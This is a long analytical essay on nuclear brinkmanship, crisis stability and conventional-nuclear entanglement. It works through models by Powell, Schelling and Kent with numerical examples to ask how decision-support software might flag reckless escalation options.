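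If both sides knew which of them was more resolute, the less resolute side would concede at the start rather than run a risk for nothing. Crises in this model therefore come from uncertainty about resolve. However, software that better estimates the adversary's resolve does not always make crises safer. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) found that reducing misperception can destabilise a crisis and that the more resolute state may lose. In the model in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987), some states are more likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolute.

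Even cautious states can engage in brinkmanship. Powell's 2003 article describes states that are very reluctant to raise the risk but sometimes even more reluctant to back down. They don't fully control what happens while the crisis continues, but they can quit at any point before disaster.

### The largest risk worth running

Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Let *V* be the value of winning the dispute, *C* the cost of conceding and *D* the cost of disaster. Conceding is worth −*C*. Standing firm with a risk *r* of disaster brings *V* with probability 1 − *r* and −*D* with probability *r*. It is worth at least as much as conceding if:

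(1 − *r*)*V* − *rD* ≥ −*C*

Rearranging gives *V* + *C* ≥ *r*(*V* + *D*), so the limit is:

*r* ≤ (*V* + *C*) / (*V* + *D*)

With *V* = *C* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the limit is 20 ÷ 1,010, or about 2 per cent.

This limit is a ceiling, because it assumes that a state that runs the risk and escapes disaster is sure to win. If there is only an even chance that the adversary will yield, and the state concedes if the adversary does not, the limit in the example falls to 1 per cent. Powell gives a case in which each state believes there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. A program that approved every act with a risk below the limit would therefore accept much more risk than the states in Powell's model.

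The formula also assumes that conceding is safe. If conceding carried a 1 per cent chance of the same disaster later, perhaps because it emboldened the adversary, the limit would rise from 2 to about 3 per cent. The decision therefore depends roughly on how much more dangerous it is to stand firm than to concede.

### Kennedy's odds

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted an air strike, but he ordered a naval "quarantine" to stop more weapons from reaching the island. The US Navy could board a ship or let it pass, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could order his ships to turn back. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes, concluded that leading American officials thought nuclear war could start without either side deliberately choosing it. They accepted some of that risk and consciously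 used it to influence Soviet choices.

According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. If *V* and *C* are equal, a one-in-three risk is acceptable only if disaster is at most five times as bad as the stake (2*V* ÷ 6*V* = 1/3). At even odds, disaster can be at most three times as bad.

Few people would say that nuclear war was only five times as bad as losing the dispute over the missiles. Kennedy may have been thinking of a war that could have stayed conventional, or speaking loosely after the event. He may also have expected a concession to lead to a later war, for instance over Berlin. But with *V* = *C* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, conceding would need to carry a 32 per cent chance of disaster before a one-in-three risk was worth running.

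Dixit, McAdams and Skeath observe in *The Cuban missile crisis as a dynamic chicken game* that theorists rarely put numbers into their models of the crisis. When the three put numbers into their own model, the risks were alarmingly high. If Kennedy's estimate of the risk was sincere and referred to nuclear war, he ran far more risk than the stakes could justify. The quarantine could still have been a better choice than the air strike, so a definition of recklessness has to consider the alternatives as well as the stakes.

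### Testing five conditions

The Model Penal Code (American Law Institute, 1962) offers a starting point by defining recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient knows the risk is substantial but is not reckless, because the patient's condition justifies it.

Crises call for two further conditions, because a staff usually has several options and because an act can start something that nobody can stop. This gives five possible conditions for calling an escalation reckless:

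1. The risk of disaster is grave.
2. The decision-makers know about the risk or could find out in time.
3. The stakes do not justify it.
4. A safer option would achieve about as much.
5. Nobody can stop the process once it has begun.

Each case below meets four of the conditions and fails the one named in the first column. If the act still seems reckless, that condition is not essential.

| Condition not met | Case | Still reckless? |
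|---|---|---|
| Grave risk | A government permanently closes a friendly state's embassy over a minor insult | No |
| Known or knowable | In a small border dispute, a missile hits a warehouse where the rival has hidden nuclear warheads that no one could have detected | No |
| Not justified by the stakes | A state facing conquest irrevocably lets field commanders fire nuclear weapons, though conventional reinforcements would hold the line | Yes |
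| Safer option | A state issues an irrevocable nuclear ultimatum over fishing rights that it cannot win in any other way | Yes |
| No means of stopping | A state sends nuclear-armed bombers towards its rival over fishing rights that it could buy, but it can recall them | Yes |

To be reckless, an escalation must therefore carry a risk that is grave and at least knowable. It then need only meet either the third condition, that the stakes do not justify the risk, or the fourth, that a safer option would avoid it. Conceding is nearly always safer, so the fourth condition counts only options that would achieve about as much as escalating. The third condition covers whether the dispute is worth the risk at all.

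The word "knowable" goes further than the legal definition. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who fails to notice a risk they should have noticed is negligent, a lesser fault than recklessness. The difference matters when a court assigns blame, but a warning comes before the decision and is most useful when officials have overlooked something. Decision support also increases what officials can know. If the software can search a database that lists the battery radar's other functions, the staff can no longer say that nobody could have known about them. An official who reads a specific warning and goes ahead consciously disregards the risk.

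An act can be dangerous even if it can be stopped. The bombers can turn back, but the rival may fire before they do. Being able to stop does limit how much risk builds up. If a confrontation carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each day, the chance over thirteen days, the usual count for the Cuban missile crisis, is about 12 per cent (1 − 0.99¹³). A model that compared only the next day's risk with the 2 per cent limit would approve continuing on every one of those days.

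A state cannot undo the risks it has already survived, which is a reason to ignore them. But a government that has predicted every day for twelve days that its rival would yield the next day has reason to doubt its forecast. At the start of a confrontation, officials could limit the risk they will accept over its whole course and have the software keep a running total, much as they could limit how far they will climb an escalation ladder.

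### Why the smallest option may not be the safest

A program might treat the mildest option on the officer's list as the safer one. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, shows why this can be wrong. In Schram's model, the longer a conventional war lasts, the more chances there are for an accident or misjudgement to turn it nuclear, and wars between evenly matched forces last longest. If *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional fight, *n* the rate at which fighting turns nuclear and *α* a number that sets how quickly it ends conventionally, the chance of a nuclear exchange is:

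*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

With invented values of *n* = 0.02 and *α* = 0.25, the chance is about 2 per cent when the sides are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5) and 0.7 per cent when the defender is much stronger (*p* = 0.9). A large deployment that would end a fight quickly could therefore be safer than a small one that would prolong it. The value of *n* is higher when a state has automated more of its launch decisions. But the model leaves out the possibility that a heavier opening attack is itself more likely to provoke a nuclear response, which Schram suggests as a subject for further research.

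Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, starts from the opposite assumption, that using more military power also creates more risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional threats against a nuclear-armed state need a limited option that can succeed militarily without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. An option too weak to succeed would not count as a safer way to reach the same goal.

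Kenkel and Schram (2024) point out in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* that coercive military capabilities change both the risk of escalation and the political result. Software therefore has to compare each option's estimated chance of achieving the aim with its estimated chance of ending in disaster. The second estimate should cover the whole conflict, however long it lasts.

### The argument against escalation aversion

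Some strategists would see any such test as a step in the wrong direction. Richard, a former commander of US Strategic Command, and Peters, a Heritage Foundation fellow, argue that American officers already fear escalation too much. In the wargames they have watched, players often use "escalatory" to mean "bad" and dismiss even fairly mild options for that reason.

In one war game, senior officers advised the president of Blue, the American side. After Red used a few low-yield nuclear weapons against a Blue partner that was not a treaty ally, the officers chose to continue with conventional support. Two moves later, Red had set off 41 nuclear weapons, some of them against Blue's treaty allies. In another game, mid-grade officers kept fighters, bombers and ground forces away from a threatened ally in case their arrival provoked Red. Red invaded, and by then it was too late to get the forces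 there.

Richard and Peters attribute these failures to the way an aggressor plans. An aggressor works out the likely response before it starts a conflict, so a restrained reply it already expected won't change its mind. Deterrence also depends on the threat of escalation, and a state weakens that threat when it declares that avoiding escalation is its priority. Software that warned against every escalatory option would have the same effect, especially if the adversary knew about it.

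The two games are weak evidence, because Richard and Peters chose them to make a point and do not report replaying either one with a firmer response. But Richard and Peters' reasoning about how aggressors plan does not depend on the games, and a definition of recklessness has to allow for it.

The five conditions allow calculated brinkmanship because they permit escalation with bounded risk. Moving forces to a threatened ally could provoke Red, but the stakes are high, Blue can withdraw the forces, and waiting may leave only more dangerous choices. A limited nuclear reply in the first game is much harder to justify. Even there, the software would have to compare it with continued conventional fighting, including the chance that Red would use more nuclear weapons. It could count restraint as the safer option only if the risk were lower over the whole conflict.

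Richard and Peters also warn against escalation that is "too hot", such as a nuclear attack on a major power's strategic forces in response to its limited invasion of a neighbour. That attack would be reckless under the definition too. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how damaging it is to concede and how often restraint leads to further attacks.

A state can sometimes win a crisis by giving up its own ability to back down, which leaves its adversary with the last chance to avoid disaster. Software that warned against such commitments would somewhat reduce its government's bargaining power. That loss seems worth accepting when the stakes are modest, because if both sides make the same commitment, neither can back down.

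### The madman theory

President Nixon's madman theory is a harder test for the definition. During the Vietnam War he wanted Hanoi and Moscow to believe that he might do anything to end it, even use nuclear weapons. "Madness can be wickedly rational," as an article on History News Network puts it. If the adversary thinks a leader hardly cares about *D*, it will expect that leader to run enormous risks and may give way sooner.

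Pretending to be a madman is dangerous even if the leader is no more willing to escalate than before, because the adversary may believe him. A government that thinks its rival might launch a nuclear attack on impulse has reason to put its own forces on alert. It also has less reason to concede, because the rival might attack anyway.

The definition therefore allows some attempts to make a leader seem irrational but not others. A private hint that the president is losing patience, tied to a clear demand, may carry little risk. In October 1969, Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, hoping that Moscow would notice and put pressure on Hanoi. The alert came without an explicit demand, so Soviet leaders had to guess its purpose, and it brought no visible change in their policy on Vietnam. A plain private warning would probably have achieved as much with less danger. If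 the risk was grave, which is hard to judge even now, the alert was reckless under the fourth condition. A model asked to draft messages that make a leader seem irrational should forecast what the adversary would do if it believed them.

### Who decides what is at stake

Analysts can estimate *r*, but *V*, *C* and *D* are political judgements that belong to the leaders responsible for the decision, or to officials acting on their instructions. A software company that builds in a default value for *D* makes part of that decision for them.

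Leaders may not want to supply numbers. In *Treatment of Escalation in the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Glaser and Davis (1983) noted a natural reluctance to base strategic analysis on numerical values for different outcomes of nuclear war. They were working on a war game in which programs replaced the human teams, and they expected the finished programs to use subjective probabilities but not explicit values. They recommended formal analysis mainly for developing and checking simpler rules.

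Software can work backwards from the risk, so it doesn't need a value as input. If *V* and *C* are equal, the limit depends only on how many times worse disaster is than the stake.

| Risk of disaster | Standing firm is worth it only if disaster is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,999 times as bad as the stake |
| 1% | 199 times |
| 2% | 99 times |
| 10% | 19 times |
| One in three | 5 times |

Suppose analysts put the risk from a strike on the battery at between 0.5 and 5 per cent. The corresponding threshold ratios are 399 and 39. If every minister thinks nuclear war would be thousands of times worse than losing the disputed water, the strike fails the test across that range, and the software should flag it. If the risk is 1 per cent and one minister's ratio is 100 while another's is 500, they will reach opposite conclusions. The software cannot settle that dispute, but it can show them that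 they disagree about the stakes, not the forecast. It should also present the strike as disputed instead of averaging their values into a single ranking.

Ministers may also disagree about whose losses belong in *D*. Powell's formula includes only the state's own. If adding the losses of the adversary's people and neighbouring countries raised *D* from 1,000 to 4,000, the limit would fall from 2 to 0.5 per cent. Software can show both limits and label each with whose losses it includes.

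The values can also change during a crisis. Glaser and Davis explain that losses may strengthen a state's resolve, and that a country that went to war to defend the status quo may no longer accept a return to it. Suppose the loss of the patrol aircraft leads ministers to double *V* and *C* from 10 to 20 while *D* stays at 1,000. The limit rises to about 4 per cent, so a strike with a 3 per cent risk that would have failed the test a week earlier now passes, although it is no less dangerous. The software can keep the earlier values and show ministers when a strike passes only because of the increase.

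## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

Powell's limit assumes that nuclear war may start by chance while a confrontation lasts. A government could also start one deliberately because it expects its rival to attack and thinks that being hit first would be worse. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis.

Crisis stability is harder to achieve than deterrence. Deterrence requires only that attacking look worse than staying at peace, and even a modest number of surviving warheads can ensure that. Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who analysed nuclear forces for decades, explains in his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), why this comparison troubled him. Leaders who think an attack is coming may no longer believe that they can have peace. They compare going first with going second, and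 they know that the other side is doing the same. Kent called the part of crisis stability that depends on the two sides' forces "first-strike stability". He did not think anyone could quantify the rest, such as stress, bad information and misjudged intentions.

Arms-race stability holds when neither side's forces give the other a reason to build more, and it can conflict with crisis stability. Schelling pointed out that worrying about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for having fewer missiles. Suppose a state needs 10 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If both sides have 40, the attacker needs two missiles per target to cut the survivors to 10. That takes 80 missiles, twice what it has. If both have 160, it needs four per target, or 640 missiles, four times what it has. The larger forces are safer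 in a crisis, though they cost more and may prompt further building. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, also warned that cuts alone could make a first strike more tempting, because the types of weapon and their basing matter more than the total.

### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would rather the burglar left quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

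Schelling found that these fears don't feed on each other between two calculating players, although he had expected them to. He scored peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5, and gave each side a fixed chance of attacking through madness or error. When that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, both still prefer to wait. When it is 80 per cent on one side, the other has to strike in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, strikes too. War becomes certain once either side's chance passes 50 per cent. Below that, worrying about the other side's worries doesn't make an attack more likely.

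A gradual spiral occurs only if the players are nervous or have imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and adjusting it to miss fewer attacks produces more false alarms. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1 per cent plus half the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. Both settle at 2 per cent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02). If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the chance it assigns to an attack by the other, both settle at 10 per cent.

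Decision-support software could worsen this spiral by exaggerating an adversary's readiness to attack. The side using the software would then respond to weaker evidence, and the adversary would have more reason to fear an attack triggered by a false alarm.

### When striking first pays

Let *F* be the cost to a state of a war in which it strikes first, *S* the cost of a war in which its rival does, and *p* the chance, by the state's own estimate, that the rival will attack if it waits. If peace costs nothing, waiting has an expected cost of *pS*. Striking costs *F* for certain, so it pays when:

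*pS* > *F*, or *p* > *F* / *S*

With *F* = 60 and *S* = 100, the limit is 0.6. Suppose the state then gathers its bombers at one exposed base. A surprise attack would now leave it much worse off, so *S* rises to 150 and the limit falls to 0.4. By making itself more vulnerable, the state has also become more likely to attack, so its rival has more to fear from it.

In 1941 the United States sent its best bombers, B-17s, to Clark Air Base in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan. NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes, *Deterrence* (2025), describe how crews parked the bombers wing tip to wing tip, ready for a quick take-off, which made them an attractive target for a Japanese first strike. The bombers gave Japan a reason to hit the base early, but they did not cause the war, since the attack on Clark came hours after Pearl Harbor.

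The formula assumes that striking first leads to the same loss even if the rival was about to launch anyway. Schelling's condition is more general and includes the case in which both sides attack at once. If the loss in that case is 80, the expected loss from striking is 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*), and the threshold for *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The simpler formula therefore overstates the incentive to strike first.

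It also assumes that a state loses nothing by staying at peace. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, a Los Alamos study, assigns a loss to peace for any state that wants to damage its rival. If that loss is *x*, the limit becomes (*F* − *x*) / (*S* − *x*). With *x* = 20, it falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If *x* exceeds 60, striking is the better choice even against a rival that would never attack, so deterrence has failed.

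In Canavan's model, a strong state can launch a large first strike with a fraction of its forces, while a weak state could launch only a small second strike with everything it has left. The strong state therefore has an incentive to strike when it can, and the weak state has an incentive to strike first if it expects an attack. Strategists call the pressure on the weak state "use-or-lose", because it may lose its weapons if it doesn't fire them early.

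### Kent and Thaler's index

In 1989 Kent and his RAND colleague David Thaler turned the comparison into an index for American and Soviet forces. They first defined the cost of a nuclear war to each side:

*C* = *D*(own) + 0.3 × (1 − *D*(rival))

Here *D* is the share of a side's people, industry, leadership and other valued assets that the war destroys. A side therefore pays for the damage it suffers and, at a discount, for the damage it fails to inflict. The index compares the cost of going first (*C*₁) with the cost of going second (*C*₂):

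index = (*C*₁ / *C*₂ for the United States) × (*C*₁ / *C*₂ for the Soviet Union)

Suppose that whichever side strikes first suffers 60 per cent damage and inflicts 90 per cent, and that each side's loss is the damage it suffers plus 0.3 times the damage the other side avoids. The loss from going first is then 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.63, and the loss from going second is 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 1.02. The ratio of the first loss to the second is about 0.62 for both sides, so the index, which is the product of the two sides' ratios, is about 0.38. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, and an index of 0 means that at least one side could go first without loss.

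Each ratio is *F* / *S*, so the index multiplies the two sides' limits. The index therefore doesn't show which side is under pressure. Limits of 0.6 and 0.6 give an index of 0.36, and so do limits of 0.9 and 0.4, although in the second pair one government is much closer to striking. Software should show both limits.

The index can also be high even when deterrence fails. Kent found that first-strike stability was robust when only one side had strong missile defences, because that side would suffer little and the other badly, whoever struck first. Neither side would gain much by striking first, but the defended side would have little to fear from starting a war.

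### Testing options in a crisis

The condition suggests that a decision-support system should flag any option that lowers either side's limit or raises either side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. The table applies this rule to some common moves by the officer's side, assuming both states have nuclear weapons.

| Option | The two sides' limits | Estimates of attack |
|---|---|---|
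| Dispersing mobile missiles | Both rise | Rival's may rise |
| Sending more submarines to sea | Both rise | Rival's may rise |
| Readying silo missiles to launch on warning | Both may rise | Rival's rises |
| Moving missile defences to cover cities | Both fall | Rival's may rise |
| Moving missile defences to cover missile silos | Both rise | Little change |
| Striking a command centre | Both fall | Both rise |
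| Setting a short ultimatum | Rival's falls | Both rise |

Moving missile launchers from their garrisons to hidden firing positions reduces what a state loses by waiting and what its rival gains by striking first, even though the move looks aggressive. Kent therefore wanted both superpowers to regard three steps as stabilising when taken early in a crisis: dispersing missiles, sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on quick alert. But he preferred forces that are safe day to day, because nobody has to make a risky decision to protect them.

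The rule would still flag dispersal if the rival might take it for preparation to attack. Suppose dispersal raises the rival's limit from 0.6 to 0.75 and its estimate of attack from 0.10 to 0.15. The gap grows from 0.50 to 0.60, so the rival is further from striking. The warning should therefore report both changes and suggest how to reduce the harmful one, for instance by telling the rival about the dispersal in advance.

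"Raising the alert level" can mean moves with different effects. A submarine at sea can survive an attack and wait for orders, but a missile in a silo survives only if someone launches it before the incoming warheads land. Putting the missile on a faster trigger protects it but leads to more false alarms. A model told only to "raise the alert level" should request details about which forces would move and what their crews could then do.

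Missile defences can make striking first more attractive. Kent's notional example gives the Soviet Union 7,000 missile warheads, the United States 5,000, and each side enough defences to stop 3,800. If the United States strikes first, Soviet defences stop all 1,500 of the warheads it can use against missile silos. The Soviet Union then retaliates with all 7,000 of its warheads, and 3,200 reach their targets. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the United States has 3,800 warheads left, and Soviet defences stop them all. The Soviet Union can therefore escape missile attack only by striking first.

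In Kent's calculations, instability was greatest when both sides had intermediate defences, a condition described as a "sinkhole". Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought a lower level of defence might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without weakening stability. Moving one battery in a crisis would have a far smaller effect than building a national system. Software should still check what the battery would protect, because defending missile silos preserves a country's ability to retaliate, while defending cities weakens its opponent's retaliation.

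A strike on a rival's command centre threatens the rival's ability to order retaliation, and the rival may expect a larger attack to follow. Waiting becomes more dangerous, so the rival has a stronger incentive to fire while it still can. The effect may be the same even if the centre mainly runs conventional forces and only partly serves nuclear ones.

Suppose the officer's government gives the rival twelve hours to leave the disputed waters or face attack. Keeping the peace is now worse for the rival because it requires a public retreat. If the retreat lowers the rival's payoff from peace by 20, its limit falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The rival also thinks an attack is more likely, since the officer's government has just threatened one, and both sides have less time to check a suspicious radar track. A longer deadline would ease the time pressure without changing the demand.

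Some of the most stabilising acts look perverse. Schelling showed that if one side might attack irrationally, both sides can be better off when its intended victim cannot launch a surprise attack. A state may therefore gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, much as a businessman might buy a padlock for a partner who can't afford one, so that each can lock the vault against the other. Kent's team found, but decided not to emphasise, that some cheating on arms-control treaties would have helped stability, because a rival could not target missiles it knew about but could not locate.

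### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

The benefits of dispersal depend on keeping the dispersed forces hidden from the rival. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that a combination of new technologies could allow persistent tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and speed up an arms race. AI could help with this tracking by sorting satellite images and sonar recordings far faster than human analysts.

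AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* calls a truly successful disarming strike nearly impossible. The attacker has to destroy the submarines and mobile launchers while also preventing the victim from launching on warning. Nikita Lalwani said in an 80,000 Hours interview that a "splendid first strike" would require the location of every weapon. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If the chance of destroying each is 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is still about 10 per cent, which few leaders would accept when one submarine can destroy many cities.

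Tracking could affect a crisis long before such a strike is possible, because the limit depends on what each government believes. A rival that fears its submarines can be tracked will see waiting as more dangerous, even if no one can track them. The state doing the tracking can't easily reassure it, since showing how little its sensors detect would reveal how to evade them. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles. It predicted that this would lead to more dangerous crises, and to larger arsenals because a state can offset better tracking by building more weapons.

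The same technologies can help the side that is hiding. A study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) lists new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces among the risks of commercial innovation, and greater confidence in warnings and more resilient deterrence among its benefits. A better warning system could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which would weaken Schelling's spiral. The net effect is uncertain, and much of the relevant evidence is secret. It would help the officer to know whether the rival could see a proposed search. An option to send surveillance aircraft over the area where the rival hides its mobile launchers deserves a flag even if the aircraft are unarmed.

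### Objections to the test

Leaders have seldom reasoned this way. Kent wanted first-strike stability to be an explicit aim of force planning and arms control, but the idea had less influence than he hoped. He once showed a chart of the sinkhole to an official from the American missile-defence programme, who put his finger near the least stable point and said, "This is where we want to be." Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argues that leaders in a crisis feel compulsions more than they see incentives, and that their judgments of how badly they would fare by going second would be erratic. This is a serious objection to using *F* / *S* to predict an attack, but it matters less for a warning, which only has to identify acts that make waiting look more dangerous. If Davis is right, software should give more weight to whatever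 frightens the rival and less to small changes in the balance of forces.

The inputs are also guesses. Canavan admits that a state's decision depends largely on its opponent's aims and likelihood of striking, which nobody can observe directly. If *F* is between 50 and 70 and *S* is between 90 and 120, the limit could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.78. Kent used his index to compare alternative forces, not as an absolute measure. The rule needs even less precision, because raising *S* lowers the limit whatever the starting values. The uncertainty matters most for moves such as dispersal, which raise both the rival's limit and its fear of attack. For these moves, the software should report that the direction of the net effect is uncertain.

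The hardest objection is that a state may want its rival to feel vulnerable. Kent recalls that in about 1985 an American interagency group criticised one of his arms-control proposals because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviets to protect their nuclear forces. He thought the criticism was badly wrong, but accepted that first-strike stability conflicts with other aims. A state that can destroy some of its rival's weapons will suffer less if war comes. The American promise to defend NATO also relied partly on Soviet fear that an invasion would get out of control. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, goes further, arguing that the United States should abandon mutual vulnerability because any two of the three largest nuclear powers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third.

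A critique by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021) traces how American officials came to treat mutual vulnerability as stabilising and missile defence as destabilising. A decision-support system should not settle that dispute by ruling out every option that threatens a rival's forces. But whichever side is right, Schelling's point still applies that a rival who fears a surprise attack is more dangerous because it may strike first. Ministers may accept that danger when they decide which forces to build over twenty years, but an officer choosing among options in a crisis needs to know if any of them would give the rival a reason to strike within hours.

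## Conventional strikes that endanger nuclear forces

A conventional attack can also give a rival a reason to strike within hours, even when the attacker does not mean to threaten the rival's nuclear weapons. A strike on the missile battery could have this effect if the battery's radar is part of the rival's early warning system for nuclear attack.

The political scientist Barry Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, examined how this could have happened in a European war in the 1980s. NATO expected to knock out Soviet air defences and hunt Soviet submarines. Destroying the air defences would also have opened a path to Soviet nuclear bases, and the hunt could have sunk submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Posen concluded that pressure for nuclear escalation could arise as "a natural accompaniment" of conventional war, even if there were no accident and neither side preferred nuclear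 use.

Nuclear and conventional missions are entangled when they share weapons, bases, sensors or communications. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, the physicist James Acton (2018) argued that the problem extends far beyond the battlefield, because conventional weapons can increasingly reach distant satellites, radars and transmitters that serve both missions. He also argued that the United States could itself escalate after a Chinese or Russian attack on American warning systems.

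### How a conventional strike could lead to nuclear use

Conventional strikes can lead to nuclear escalation most directly by damaging nuclear forces or the communications and sensors they need. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives the example of Russian early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. In a conventional war, the United States might destroy these radars to protect its satellites, which would make Russia less able to detect an incoming nuclear attack. If the United States hit Russia's warning satellites instead, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so that it could fire quickly if its radars failed or detected an attack. Its officers would then have less time to recognise a false alarm.

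A government can also mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, or the reverse. China's DF-26 missile can carry either type of warhead, and its DF-21 comes in nuclear and conventional versions. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) uses the term "false negative" for mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one. American intelligence made this mistake in 1962 with about eighty Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba, so invasion plans underestimated the island's defences. In a future war, the same mistake could lead the United States to destroy Chinese nuclear missiles while trying to hit conventional ones.

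The opposite error is a false positive. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near North Korea as a conventional show of resolve. The B-1B had lost its nuclear mission in 1994 and could no longer carry nuclear weapons, but North Korea called one of the exercises a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", though it may have been exaggerating for effect. Acton also describes a false positive from October 1973, when an unreliable radiation detector led the CIA to report that a Soviet freighter was probably carrying nuclear warheads to Egypt. The report contributed to the United States raising the readiness of its nuclear forces.

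A rival may also mistake a limited strike for the start of a disarming one. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear launches and also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. If those defences were stopping most of China's conventional missiles, Beijing might attack the satellites to get more missiles through. Washington could then wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack was coming, an error that Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

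Losing a few satellites could have a large effect. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, wrote that once older systems retired, the United States would have only six satellites for detecting an attack and four for communicating with its nuclear forces. In that year's review of its nuclear policy, the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response to attacks on such systems. Acton thought the threat was not credible because an attack on a satellite would probably kill nobody.

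Washington might escalate even if it didn't expect a nuclear attack soon. American plans include "damage limitation", which means destroying some of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. This requires good sensors, so leaders who were losing satellites might feel they had to act while they still could. Acton does not believe such an operation would work against Russia or China, but leaders who overestimate its chances could still be reluctant to give up the option.

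### Talmadge's case and the replies

Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) applies this reasoning to a conventional war between China and the United States. She argues that Chinese leaders could reasonably fear that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear arsenal, and might see limited nuclear use as their least bad response. A shorter 2018 version, reprinted in Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, goes through the targets in a war over Taiwan.

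At sea, China's attack submarines and nuclear missile submarines share transmitters on shore, so destroying these would cut off both. An American crew might also sink a missile submarine after mistaking it for an attack submarine. China had four missile submarines at the time, so two such mistakes would have destroyed half of its sea-based nuclear force. On land, nuclear and conventional missile brigades often belonged to the same base headquarters and probably shared supply networks. American aircraft would have to weaken China's air defences to reach the conventional missiles, which would also leave many nuclear missiles less protected. Beijing would have to interpret all this with poor information, since American campaigns usually try to blind the enemy.

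Talmadge's historical evidence is the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders became convinced three times that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent, and once suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators was carrying nuclear weapons. They put their nuclear forces on alert, although Soviet archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to carry out its threats. The episode is good evidence that fear can distort a government's judgement in a crisis, but weaker evidence that this can lead to nuclear use, because China eventually agreed to talks.

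Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the region, put the odds of a nuclear crisis between the United States and China at "somewhere between nil and zero". He defended that estimate in a reply to Talmadge, reprinted in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018). Blair expected a war over islands, in which attacks on the mainland would hit ports, air bases and command centres that are physically separate from China's intercontinental nuclear forces. He wrote that American planners take great care to avoid nuclear targets, and that if a strike hit one by mistake, Beijing would wait to see whether a sustained campaign was under way. He thought the greater danger would come if a Chinese attempt to seize an island was failing.

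Chinese views of nuclear war support part of Blair's case. *Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel 2019) found that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, a belief that would discourage even limited nuclear use. But they are also confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, while American officials are more inclined to think a nuclear war could be controlled. The paper concludes that these opposing beliefs make escalation more likely.

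Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the theory more broadly. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because leaders with vulnerable weapons nearly always have other choices. They also argue that the theory's supporters rarely explain why a leader would start a nuclear war and risk devastating retaliation. They add that nuclear-armed states have used and threatened dual-capable systems for decades without any of these cases leading to nuclear use. They therefore recommend that the United States keep such systems on its target lists.

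This is a strong objection to the idea that leaders will automatically use their remaining nuclear forces if some are damaged. It is a weaker objection to the idea that they might take the intermediate steps Acton and colleagues describe, such as dispersing missiles, issuing threats or preparing to launch on warning. Any of these steps could make the crisis less stable.

Blair and Talmadge both think the danger depends on whether China's losses look like a campaign against its nuclear forces. Blair expects planners to avoid giving that impression, whereas Talmadge thinks the usual American way of fighting would give it. China has since built hundreds of new missile silos, which make a successful disarming strike harder. Even so, software that checked each target separately would miss how the losses look together, which both consider decisive.

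### How a target ranking selects shared systems

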